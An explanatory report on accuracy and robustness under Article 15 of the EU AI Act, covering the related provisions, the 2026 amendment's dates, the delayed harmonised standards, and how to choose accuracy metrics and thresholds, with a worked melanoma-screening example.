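# Accuracy and robustness under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, and how to test machine-learning systems for them

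## What does Article 15 require, of whom and from when?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout their lifecycle. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 15 is among the last parts to apply, from December 2027 for some systems and from August 2028 for others.

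Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, such as an error rate for recruitment software or a detection rate for medical software, and it names no test. Whoever sells the system therefore has to choose the measure and the level, run the tests, and justify those choices to an outsider.

The Act does not define accuracy or robustness either. The nearest term it defines is "performance", meaning "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. Accuracy in the Act is best read in a similar way, as how well the system performs its task by whatever metrics suit that task. Machine-learning engineers often use the word more narrowly to mean classification accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, which is only one of many metrics.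 Robustness is the ability to keep performing despite errors, faults, inconsistencies and changed conditions.

### Models, systems and tests

Article 15 applies to an AI system, which consists of a model and the surrounding components that make it usable. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training program has fitted to example data. In a recruitment tool, the model may only turn the text of a CV into a score between 0 and 1. The system also includes the software that extracts the text from an uploaded PDF, the cut-off score below which an application is excluded, and the screen that shows a recruiter the shortlist. A provider who tests only the model will therefore miss errors elsewhere in the system, such as the extraction software scrambling the lines of a two-column CV.

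A test set is data that developers keep out of training and tuning and use only to estimate performance. The Act uses the term "testing data", meaning data for an independent evaluation to confirm the system's expected performance before it goes on the market. An evaluation harness is the software, data and procedures used to run a fixed set of tests on a system and record the results. A simple harness might be a script that feeds 2,000 stored CVs through the recruitment tool, compares the shortlist with the judgements of experienced recruiters, and stores the scores with the tool's version number.

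### Which systems, and who is responsible

A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through its use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A tool that filters job applications is a typical case. Annex III systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Providers who rely on this exemption must still register the system in an EU database, as the law firm Cooley notes.

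The other way for an AI system to be high-risk is through product-safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. A system qualifies if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the product before sale. Software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans will usually meet both conditions, because it counts as a medical device. AI that only adds convenience or optimises performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

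Among the products covered by Annex I, Article 15 applies directly only to those under the laws in Section A, which include medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply to Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, so the requirements have to be added through each sector's own laws. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B in 2026, and the European Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are meant to help companies and authorities decide whether a system is high-risk.

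The duties in Article 15 fall on the provider, which is the company, public body or person that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells the recruitment tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. If the chain builds the tool for its own hiring, it is both. A deployer can also become a provider later by putting its own name on a high-risk system, by modifying it substantially, or by changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

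Providers often buy the model or other components from a supplier. Article 25 requires the two to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The agreement matters for testing because a provider can hardly explain a change in its results if the supplier replaces the model without notice.

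### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 contains the main duty. Providers must design and develop high-risk systems so that they achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 15*, "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". A good test result in the week before launch is evidence that a system has reached an appropriate level, but little evidence that it will stay there.

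Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology bodies (the institutes that maintain measurement standards) and other stakeholders. It places no duty on providers, but it helps to explain why the rest of the article is so general, because the legislators had no agreed measurement methods to refer to.

Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. Article 15 requires a declared level only for accuracy, but Article 13 requires the instructions to cover robustness and cybersecurity as well.

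Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly when people or other systems interact with it. On its face, this is a stricter standard than "appropriate". Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

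The same paragraph has a special rule for systems that keep learning after release. The provider must eliminate feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from, or reduce the risk of them as far as possible, and mitigate any that remain. Suppose the recruitment tool retrains itself every month on the people the company has hired. If it scores graduates of one college too low, few of them are shortlisted or hired, and the next month's training data appear to confirm the low scores.

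Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, meaning resilience against unauthorised people who exploit weaknesses to change how a system behaves. It lists data poisoning (tampering with training data), model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) and adversarial examples (inputs crafted to cause a mistake). Adversarial examples overlap with robustness. If software misses a tumour because a faulty scanner added noise to the image, the failure belongs under paragraph 4, but it belongs under paragraph 5 if somebody altered the pixels to cause the miss. A test of the software's response to altered images may serve for both.

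### The provisions that turn the duty into evidence

Several neighbouring articles require a provider to show that its system is accurate enough, which Article 15 alone would let it assert without evidence. These articles also determine much of what a test harness has to produce.

Under Article 8, providers must meet the requirements in light of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Performance that was respectable when development began may therefore look weak by the time the system is sold, if comparable products have improved. It is hard to say what this means for an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

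Article 9, on risk management, contains the duty to test. Testing must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the other requirements, including Article 15. It must take place before the system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Article 9*, in the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, also requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

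"Prior defined" rules out choosing a flattering metric after running the tests. The Act doesn't define "probabilistic thresholds", but the natural reading is a limit on how often the system may fail. For example, the maker of the scan software might write down in March that the software must mark at least 90% of actual tumours, and that the test must support this figure with 95% confidence. If the test in June gives 87%, the system has failed, and the maker cannot lower the threshold to 85%. The dated record of the March decision is part of the evidence.

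Under *Article 13*, the instructions for use must tell the deployer the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested the system "and which can be expected". They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. The phrase "can be expected" makes the figure a forecast as well as a report of past tests. If the score comes from clean scans at one hospital, the instructions have to address whether a clinic with older scanners can expect the same result.

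For authorities and assessors there is a longer file, the technical documentation under Article 11. Annex IV lists its contents. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4*, these include:

- the validation and testing procedures, with the main characteristics of the data;
- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and for any discriminatory effects the system might have;
- the logs of the tests and every report on them, with a date and the signature of whoever is responsible.

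The annex also requires the provider to state the system's overall expected accuracy, its accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom it is intended to be used, and why the performance metrics are appropriate for it. Many engineering teams keep their results in a dashboard that overwrites itself with every new version, which would not meet these terms. The Act requires providers to keep their logs, break down accuracy by group, and name a person responsible for each report.

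Small and medium-sized companies may supply the Annex IV elements in a simplified way. Since the 2026 amendment, small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown that category) may do the same. Notified bodies must accept the Commission's form for this.

Article 17 requires every provider to have a quality management system that specifies the test and validation procedures staff must carry out before, during and after development, and how often. The amended text makes the effort proportionate to the size of the organisation, but still requires the rigour needed for compliance.

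### Who checks, and what a breach can cost

Every high-risk system goes through a conformity assessment before sale to demonstrate that it meets the requirements. Article 43 provides two basic routes. In the first, internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation and declares conformity. In the second, they are checked by a notified body, an independent organisation designated for the task by a member state.

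Article 43 of the Act prescribes internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The recruitment tool falls in one of those seven, so no outsider has to see its test reports before it goes on sale. The first independent reader may well be a market surveillance authority investigating a complaint, perhaps years later, after the original engineers have left.

The exception is biometric systems, whose providers may choose between the two routes only if they have applied harmonised standards in full, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has requested, and most of those for high-risk AI do not exist yet. Until they do, a biometric provider has to use a notified body.

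Products under Section A of Annex I follow their own sector's procedure, with the AI requirements added. For the scan software, the notified body that already assesses the medical device normally assesses these requirements too. Besides reading the file, a notified body can obtain access to the training and test data and demand further tests. If the provider's testing does not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. The 2026 amendment added the provider's quality management system to this assessment. In some sectors, a manufacturer can avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, but only if these also cover all the AI requirements.

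A provider whose system falls short of Article 15 breaches its duty under Article 16 to ensure compliance. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for this, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for small mid-caps, the lower of the two applies. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, and a firm with a turnover of €10 million a fine of up to €300,000. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from an authority or a notified body carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A test report that leaves out failed runs could fall under that rule even if the system complies with Article 15.

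National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible for many systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with its orders.

### The 2026 amendment and the dates

Article 15 applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The original Act set these dates at 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal, the gazette in which new EU laws are printed, on 24 July 2026. Its recitals explain the delay by saying that standards were late and national authorities were set up late.

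None of the 43 points that amend the AI Act changes the wording of Article 15, and the copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, which includes the new dates, matches the earlier text. Articles 8, 9 and 13 are also unchanged.

Two related changes affect how Article 15 will work. First, the Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to Annex I products where sector law already protects people equally well. A maker of medical software cannot yet know whether those rules will reduce its duties. Second, a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, now counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, though not those for accuracy and robustness.

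If a provider placed a high-risk system on the market or put it into service before the relevant date, the Act applies only once the system's design changes significantly. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 clarifies that this rule applies to the type and model, not to each individual copy. A firm that lawfully sells the first copy of its recruitment tool in November 2027 can go on selling copies in 2029 without meeting Article 15, as long as the design stays the same. This condition is strict for machine-learning products, because few vendors leave a model unchanged for years. The original Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a substantial modification for a system that never had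 an initial assessment.

The exemption is temporary for systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The safer reading is that this deadline only ends the exemption for old systems, because it appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market and the original Act contained the same date. Cooley instead lists it as a new, later deadline for public-sector systems in general. Under the safer reading, a provider that releases a new Annex III system for a ministry in 2028 must meet Article 15 from the first day.

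## Which standards will spell out the requirements, and what can a provider rely on until then?

EU legislators left the technical detail of Article 15 to harmonised standards. By early December 2026, none existed for accuracy or robustness. The first standard cited for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. It sets out how a provider should organise its testing, but doesn't specify which metrics to use or how good the results have to be.

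### How a standard acquires legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve, and left the technical detail to standards bodies. For the AI Act those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which drafts the standards.

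The Commission requests a standard and the committee drafts it. Anyone may then comment on the draft in a public enquiry, after which the members of CEN and CENELEC vote. Finally, the Commission checks the text against the law and its own request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The standard has no legal effect until the reference is published, as the Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman.

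Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, a system that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must start by assuming that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption does not extend to other requirements. For example, a future standard might cover the duty in Article 15(3) to declare accuracy in the instructions, but not the duty in Article 15(1) to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The maker of a recruitment tool could then follow every clause and still have to show that the tool's error rate was acceptable.

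The presumption has other limits. It lasts only as long as the reference stays in the Official Journal, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a reference after an objection from a member state or the European Parliament. It doesn't extend to other laws that apply to the same product. Under Article 82 of the Act, authorities can also act against even a compliant system if it presents a risk. Standards are voluntary, so a provider may prove compliance by its own means instead. Every provider has to do that for accuracy and robustness until the missing standards arrive.

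### What the Commission asked for

The current request to the standards bodies is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It replaced a request from May 2023, which predated the final text of the Act. Although CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024, the new request gave them only ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, and they missed that deadline. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again before the work on Article 15 is finished.

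The Commission's request covers ten areas, with separate entries for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It defines accuracy broadly as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The Commission wants specifications that ensure an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must select metrics and levels, declare them, measure them reliably and validate that they work, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. "Where justified", the standards should also offer tools and metrics for particular kinds of system. That qualification leaves the committee free to write a general method and few specific levels. Since providers select the metrics and levels, a European error limit for recruitment software looks unlikely.

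The Commission wrote much less about robustness. The specifications must "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(4), which would include faults, backup plans and the feedback loops of systems that keep learning, but the request specifies no metric or method.

In all ten areas, a standard must contain testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria where applicable. It must also include an annex listing which legal requirements it covers and which it leaves out. A provider can check this annex before relying on the standard.

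The Commission also defined "state of the art" for the committee as technical capability that is accepted as good practice and rests on consolidated findings. This need not include the latest experimental research. The definition guides the committee and does not bind a court, but it supports the sensible reading of Article 8 that a provider need not match newly published laboratory results.

### Where the drafts stand

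JTC 21 first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in a single document, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). CEN-CENELEC's draft quality-management standard, *prEN 18286* (October 2025), lists it as the second part of an "AI trustworthiness framework". Part 1 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight.

By July 2026 the committee had rearranged the series. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, lists logging, transparency and human oversight as parts 1 to 3 and has no entry for accuracy or robustness. Accuracy and robustness returned as new projects on 4 August 2026. Part 4 covers accuracy, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project list of Germany's national standards body, and part 5 covers robustness. DIN lists no draft or expected publication date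 for either part.

DIN still lists the old number, prEN 18229-2, under the title "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the abstract describes a document on transparency. A provider who orders it because of its title will probably receive the wrong text.

According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. It is therefore unlikely to give a detection rate for tumour-detection software.

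The timing can be estimated roughly from EN 18286, which was at public enquiry in October 2025 and whose citation took effect twelve months later. At that pace, parts 4 and 5 would have to go to enquiry by about the start of December 2026 for the Commission to cite them by 2 December 2027, when Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems. No draft is listed, so they will probably be late for those systems. An enquiry in the summer of 2027 would be soon enough for Annex I products, which have until August 2028. The committee may save time by reusing text from the old combined document, or lose time if members disagree about the content.

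An earlier, more hopeful forecast gave April 2027 for several of the missing standards. It comes from CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, a digital-policy project's summary of reporting by the news outlet Euractiv. The summary appeared before the rearrangement, and two projects begun in August 2026 seem unlikely to meet that date.

Some related standards are further along or cover narrower subjects. For the scan software, the relevant one is prEN 18281, on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. The recruitment tool reads text, so the relevant one is ISO/IEC 23282, an international standard on evaluating the accuracy of language processing systems, which Europe plans to adopt. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 lists both as supporting standards, separate from the primary ones that its drafters expected to carry an annex linking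 them to the Act. These two may therefore supply useful test methods without themselves giving a presumption of conformity.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers adversarial examples, a topic that overlaps with robustness. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it offers objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given security goal.

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
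|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited; in effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began 4 August 2026; no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began 4 August 2026; no draft listed |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | Under development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language processing | Under development in July 2026 |
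| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft dated June 2026 |

### What EN 18286 demands of testing

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 was published. Its effect on testing is mainly procedural.

The October 2025 draft shows what kind of procedure to expect, though the committee could still revise the wording before adoption. It distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means showing with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, for example that the scan software marks at least 90% of tumours. Validation means showing that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose, so the maker would also have to show that 90% is enough for a screening clinic.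 The draft includes a note to prevent confusion with "validation data", which machine-learning engineers use to tune a model.

Before testing starts, the provider must write down accuracy and robustness requirements that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable. Its test plans must suit the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must include numerical limits, ranges or other verifiable measures for accepting a result, and describe the test conditions in enough detail to reproduce the test. The provider must keep written evidence of the results, its conclusions and any action taken. It must also be able to trace each version of the system to its documentation, and to check that components, data and testing services from suppliers meet its requirements.

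After the first release, the provider decides how often to repeat validation. Under the draft, it must also complete validation before releasing a modification, even one too small to count as a "substantial modification" under the Act. A software firm that updates its recruitment model every two weeks would need a validation procedure it can run that often.

Yet the draft's table of the legal requirements it covers does not mention Article 15. The table lists the duty to draw up technical documentation, most of Article 17 on quality management, and Article 72 on monitoring after sale. A firm that follows the standard can show that it set a limit for its recruitment tool, tested the tool against it and kept the results, but it needs other evidence to argue that the limit was appropriate. For more on accuracy testing, the draft refers readers to prEN 18229-2, a number now used for the standard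 on transparency.

### What else a provider can use

The strongest substitute for a missing standard would be a common specification, a set of technical rules that the Commission adopts under Article 41. It can adopt one if, among other things, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver something inadequate. Following a common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard. A provider who departs from one must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, which makes these specifications nearly compulsory.

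In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission stated that it was not planning any common specifications "at this stage", so none is expected for accuracy or robustness. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. For the case where a standard never arrives, the Commission mentioned only guidance.

CADE reported that the Commission was already drafting such guidelines, to be used if standards were still unavailable. They would be non-binding, and following them would not give a presumption of conformity either. But they would show how the Commission interprets Article 15, and a provider that had followed them would be in a better position before a national authority than one that had devised its own method.

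The benchmarks that the Commission must encourage under Article 15(2) offer less certainty. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Article 15(2) sets no deadline for producing benchmarks, and a good score has no special legal status. The score is evidence only to the extent that the tasks resemble the system's intended purpose.

Several international standards already exist, including the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Portail Qualité also lists ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance in tasks such as classification, and the ISO/IEC 42119 series, on testing AI, both of which were still under development in July 2026. None of these gives a presumption of conformity unless CEN and CENELEC turn it into a European standard and the Commission cites it. They can still help a provider show that it chose a recognised method.

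Commission officials examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and found it unsuitable for meeting Article 17 because its concept of "risk" and its overall objective differ from the Act's. A company certified under the standard may have good internal procedures, but it cannot present the certificate as proof of compliance with the Act.

### The consequence for biometric systems

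For most Annex III systems, the lack of standards makes the evidence harder to prepare but doesn't change the assessment procedure. Providers of biometric systems also can't use internal control, because Article 43 allows it only with harmonised standards or common specifications.

The citation of EN 18286 alone does not allow a provider of face-recognition software to assess its own system. The provider would also need cited standards for the technical requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity, and would have to apply all of them. Self-assessment therefore becomes possible only when the last of these standards is cited. On present dates, that is likely to be the standard on accuracy or the one on robustness. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the provider must go to a notified body for the restricted part.

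A biometric provider that wants to launch in December 2027 should therefore expect a longer discussion than usual with its notified body. The notified body will have no European standard for accuracy or robustness either, so the provider will have to explain its choice of metrics and thresholds from first principles. Notified bodies may also be short of capacity, since the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mention delays in setting up conformity assessment at national level.

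### The dispute over delay and authorship

Everyone involved accepts that the standards are late. The Commission said it was "aware and concerned" and urged CEN and CENELEC to act. Its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and structure, and how they fitted together. Some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act until standards were available, arguing that companies cannot comply without clear technical benchmarks. The 2026 amendment instead postponed the duties to fixed dates, when they will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

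*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the excessive demands on high-risk systems more than the delay, and argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" by postponing those demands. The criticism is partly fair for accuracy and robustness. The extra sixteen months for Annex III systems did not change what providers have to prove, and may not be long enough to produce the standards.

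People disagree more bitterly about who should write the standards. How many qualified applicants a recruitment tool may wrongly reject is partly a technical question, but it also concerns the applicants' rights. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued before the Act was final that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights.

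Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, then counted who sat on JTC 21. Of 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%, while civil society had 9%, as Euronews (2025) reported. The Commission responded with a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ less than they seem to, because some of the independents may be consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as business and the Commission as non-business. Both figures are hard to check because the committee's membership list does not show professional affiliations.

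The Commission's responsibility was also in dispute. In January 2025 it told the campaigners that it was "not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produce (European Commission, 2025). The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice required the Commission to monitor the work in detail. The Commission accepted that duty and said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. It maintained that it may not interfere in the technical content, and it defended industry's central role on the grounds that companies have the expertise and will be the main users of the standards. It also argued that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

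On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions.

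CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part, and the Commission refuses access to them on commercial grounds. The Commission accepts a duty to disclose a harmonised standard only once it is cited in the Official Journal. A provider that wants to influence the accuracy and robustness texts early therefore has to join the work through its national standards body. Others will have to wait for the public enquiry to read and comment on the drafts.

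## What is an appropriate level of accuracy?

In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission defined accuracy broadly, as how well a system performs its task, and distinguished this from "statistical accuracy", its term for classification accuracy. A provider therefore has to decide what performing the task well means before it can measure accuracy.

Under Recital 74 of the AI Act, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, but neither criterion gives a number by itself.

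The definition is broad enough to include qualities that engineers would not normally call accuracy. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2025) mentions response time and completeness of output. He suggests choosing the criteria that matter most for the system's risks. Speed matters in a connected car, where a late answer can cause a crash, but hardly matters in a recruitment tool, where the main danger is rejecting people who could do the job.

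### The main metrics

A system that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Take a tool that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A true positive (TP) is a melanoma that the tool flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is an alarm about a healthy person, and a true negative (TN) is a healthy person whom the tool clears. The basic metrics are ratios of these four counts:

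- Classification accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all answers that are right.
- Sensitivity, also called recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of melanomas that the tool finds.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy people whom it clears.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.

Expected cost weights each kind of error by a judgement of how bad it is. If a missed melanoma costs C_FN, a false alarm costs C_FP and the tool examines N people, the expected cost per person is (C_FN × FN + C_FP × FP) / N. The costs can be in euros, years of life or any other unit, as long as both use the same one.

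Calibration matters when a system gives a probability instead of a yes or no. A tool is well calibrated if about 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% chance of melanoma have it, and the same holds for every other score. Testers usually sort the scores into bands and compare the average score in each band with the actual share of melanomas. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of people in each band: the sum over all bands of (n / N) × |actual share − average score|, where n is the number of people in the band and N is the total number of people.

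### A screening example

Suppose a health service screens 100,000 people, of whom 200 have melanoma. A program that always answers "no" is right about the other 99,800, so its classification accuracy is 99.8%, though it never finds a cancer.

A tool with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity finds 190 of the 200 melanomas. It also raises false alarms for 5% of the 99,800 healthy people, or 4,990 of them. Its classification accuracy is 95.0%, almost five percentage points below that of the useless program. Only 190 of its 5,180 alarms are correct, a precision of 3.7%. A third, more selective tool might find 100 melanomas and raise 100 false alarms.

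| | Always "no" | Sensitive tool | Selective tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 | 190 | 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4,990 | 100 |
| Classification accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 50.0% | 95.0% | 74.9% |
| Precision | undefined | 3.7% | 50.0% |
| Total cost if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms | 4,000 | 5,190 | 2,100 |
| Total cost if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms | 20,000 | 5,990 | 10,100 |

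In the last two rows, the unit of harm is one false alarm. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 20 false alarms, the selective tool is the best of the three options, and screening with the sensitive tool is worse than not screening. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the sensitive tool is clearly the best. The two tools are equally good when a miss is as bad as about 54 false alarms.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real skin-cancer app that claimed an accuracy of 99.8%. According to the press headline it cites, this was the app's accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which may mean that 99.8% of its negative answers were right. In the screening example, the program that always says "no" would achieve the same figure.

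Precision also depends heavily on where a deployer uses the tool. At a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has melanoma, the sensitive tool would find 95 of the 100 melanomas among 1,000 patients and raise 45 false alarms, giving a precision of 68%. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not, since a specialist's patients tend to have more ambiguous moles. A declared precision is therefore of little use unless the instructions also state how common melanoma was among the people tested.

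The same problem affects calibration. Melanomas are rare, so developers often train and test on image collections where melanoma is far more common than in the population. If half the images show melanoma, 95% of the sensitive tool's alarms are right. A doctor who sees "95% likely" during mass screening would be badly misled, because the true figure there is 3.7%. The provider can rescale the scores, but only if it knows roughly how common the disease will be among the deployer's patients.

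### The value judgements in a metric

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that developers make value judgements throughout an evaluation, often without noticing. They examine how developers choose test data, select and balance metrics, and set the acceptance threshold.

A provider that relies on classification accuracy treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary appointment as equally bad, whether or not it means to. One common remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives the few sick people as much total weight as the many healthy ones. But this also fixes how much each kind of error counts. In the screening example, one missed melanoma lowers sensitivity by 1/200, while one false alarm lowers specificity by 1/99,800, so balanced accuracy weights a miss 499 times as heavily as a false alarm, simply because healthy people are 499 times as common.

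The alternative is to choose the ratio openly and multiply the penalty for one kind of error by it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss this option and the ethical objection that a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service may have no common scale. The objection is serious, but a provider still makes the comparison even without writing down a number. Choosing the sensitive tool over the selective one means accepting about 54 extra false alarms for each extra melanoma found. An assessor can discuss that trade-off much more easily if it is in the file.

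Balancing several metrics raises the same difficulty. Many developers combine precision and sensitivity into one number, the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity / (β² × precision + sensitivity)

A β of 1 gives the common F1 score, and a higher β gives more weight to sensitivity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of β is not linear, so even someone who knows how much more sensitivity matters can't easily find the right value. In the screening example, the selective tool scores 0.50 and the sensitive tool 0.16 even with a β of 2, which looks like a clear preference for sensitivity. The sensitive tool scores higher only when β exceeds about 5.2.

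Another popular summary, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole. It measures how well the model ranks cases across all possible cut-offs, but a clinic uses only one. A model with a good AUROC can therefore still miss many melanomas at the clinic's cut-off.

Reporting each metric separately is more informative and better suits the Act's documentation rules. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the technical documentation must describe what the system is designed to optimise for and any trade-offs the provider made in meeting the requirements. An assessor could not learn either from an F-score alone. However, separate reporting makes the next step harder, because the provider has to set a threshold for every metric.

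### How to justify a threshold

An acceptance threshold is the result, fixed before testing, that a system must reach to pass. It differs from the cut-off, which is the score at which the system raises an alarm. Developers can adjust the cut-off during development so that the system meets the threshold. Providers can justify a threshold by comparing the system with existing practice, human performance or the state of the art, or by working out how much harm is tolerable.

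Existing practice is a natural starting point for setting the required accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while other people see a specialist only if their general practitioner notices a suspicious mole. A tool that replaces the yearly examinations would have to perform better than the dermatologists, while one that only supplements the general practitioner's check could be acceptable at a lower level of accuracy. The same software may therefore need a different threshold for each intended purpose.

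This method is weak when existing practice is bad or nobody has measured it. Few employers know how many good applicants their recruiters reject, because they never see how those applicants would have done in the job. If the system performs an entirely new task, there is no existing practice to compare it with.

Schnurr proposes as a general minimum that a high-risk system be as accurate as the average human who does the task, or as a conventional technical system if one is in common use and does better than people. He reasons that AI brings additional risks, such as opaque decisions, so it should at least be as accurate as what it replaces. He considers requiring a margin above human performance to offset those risks, but doubts that anyone could calculate it.

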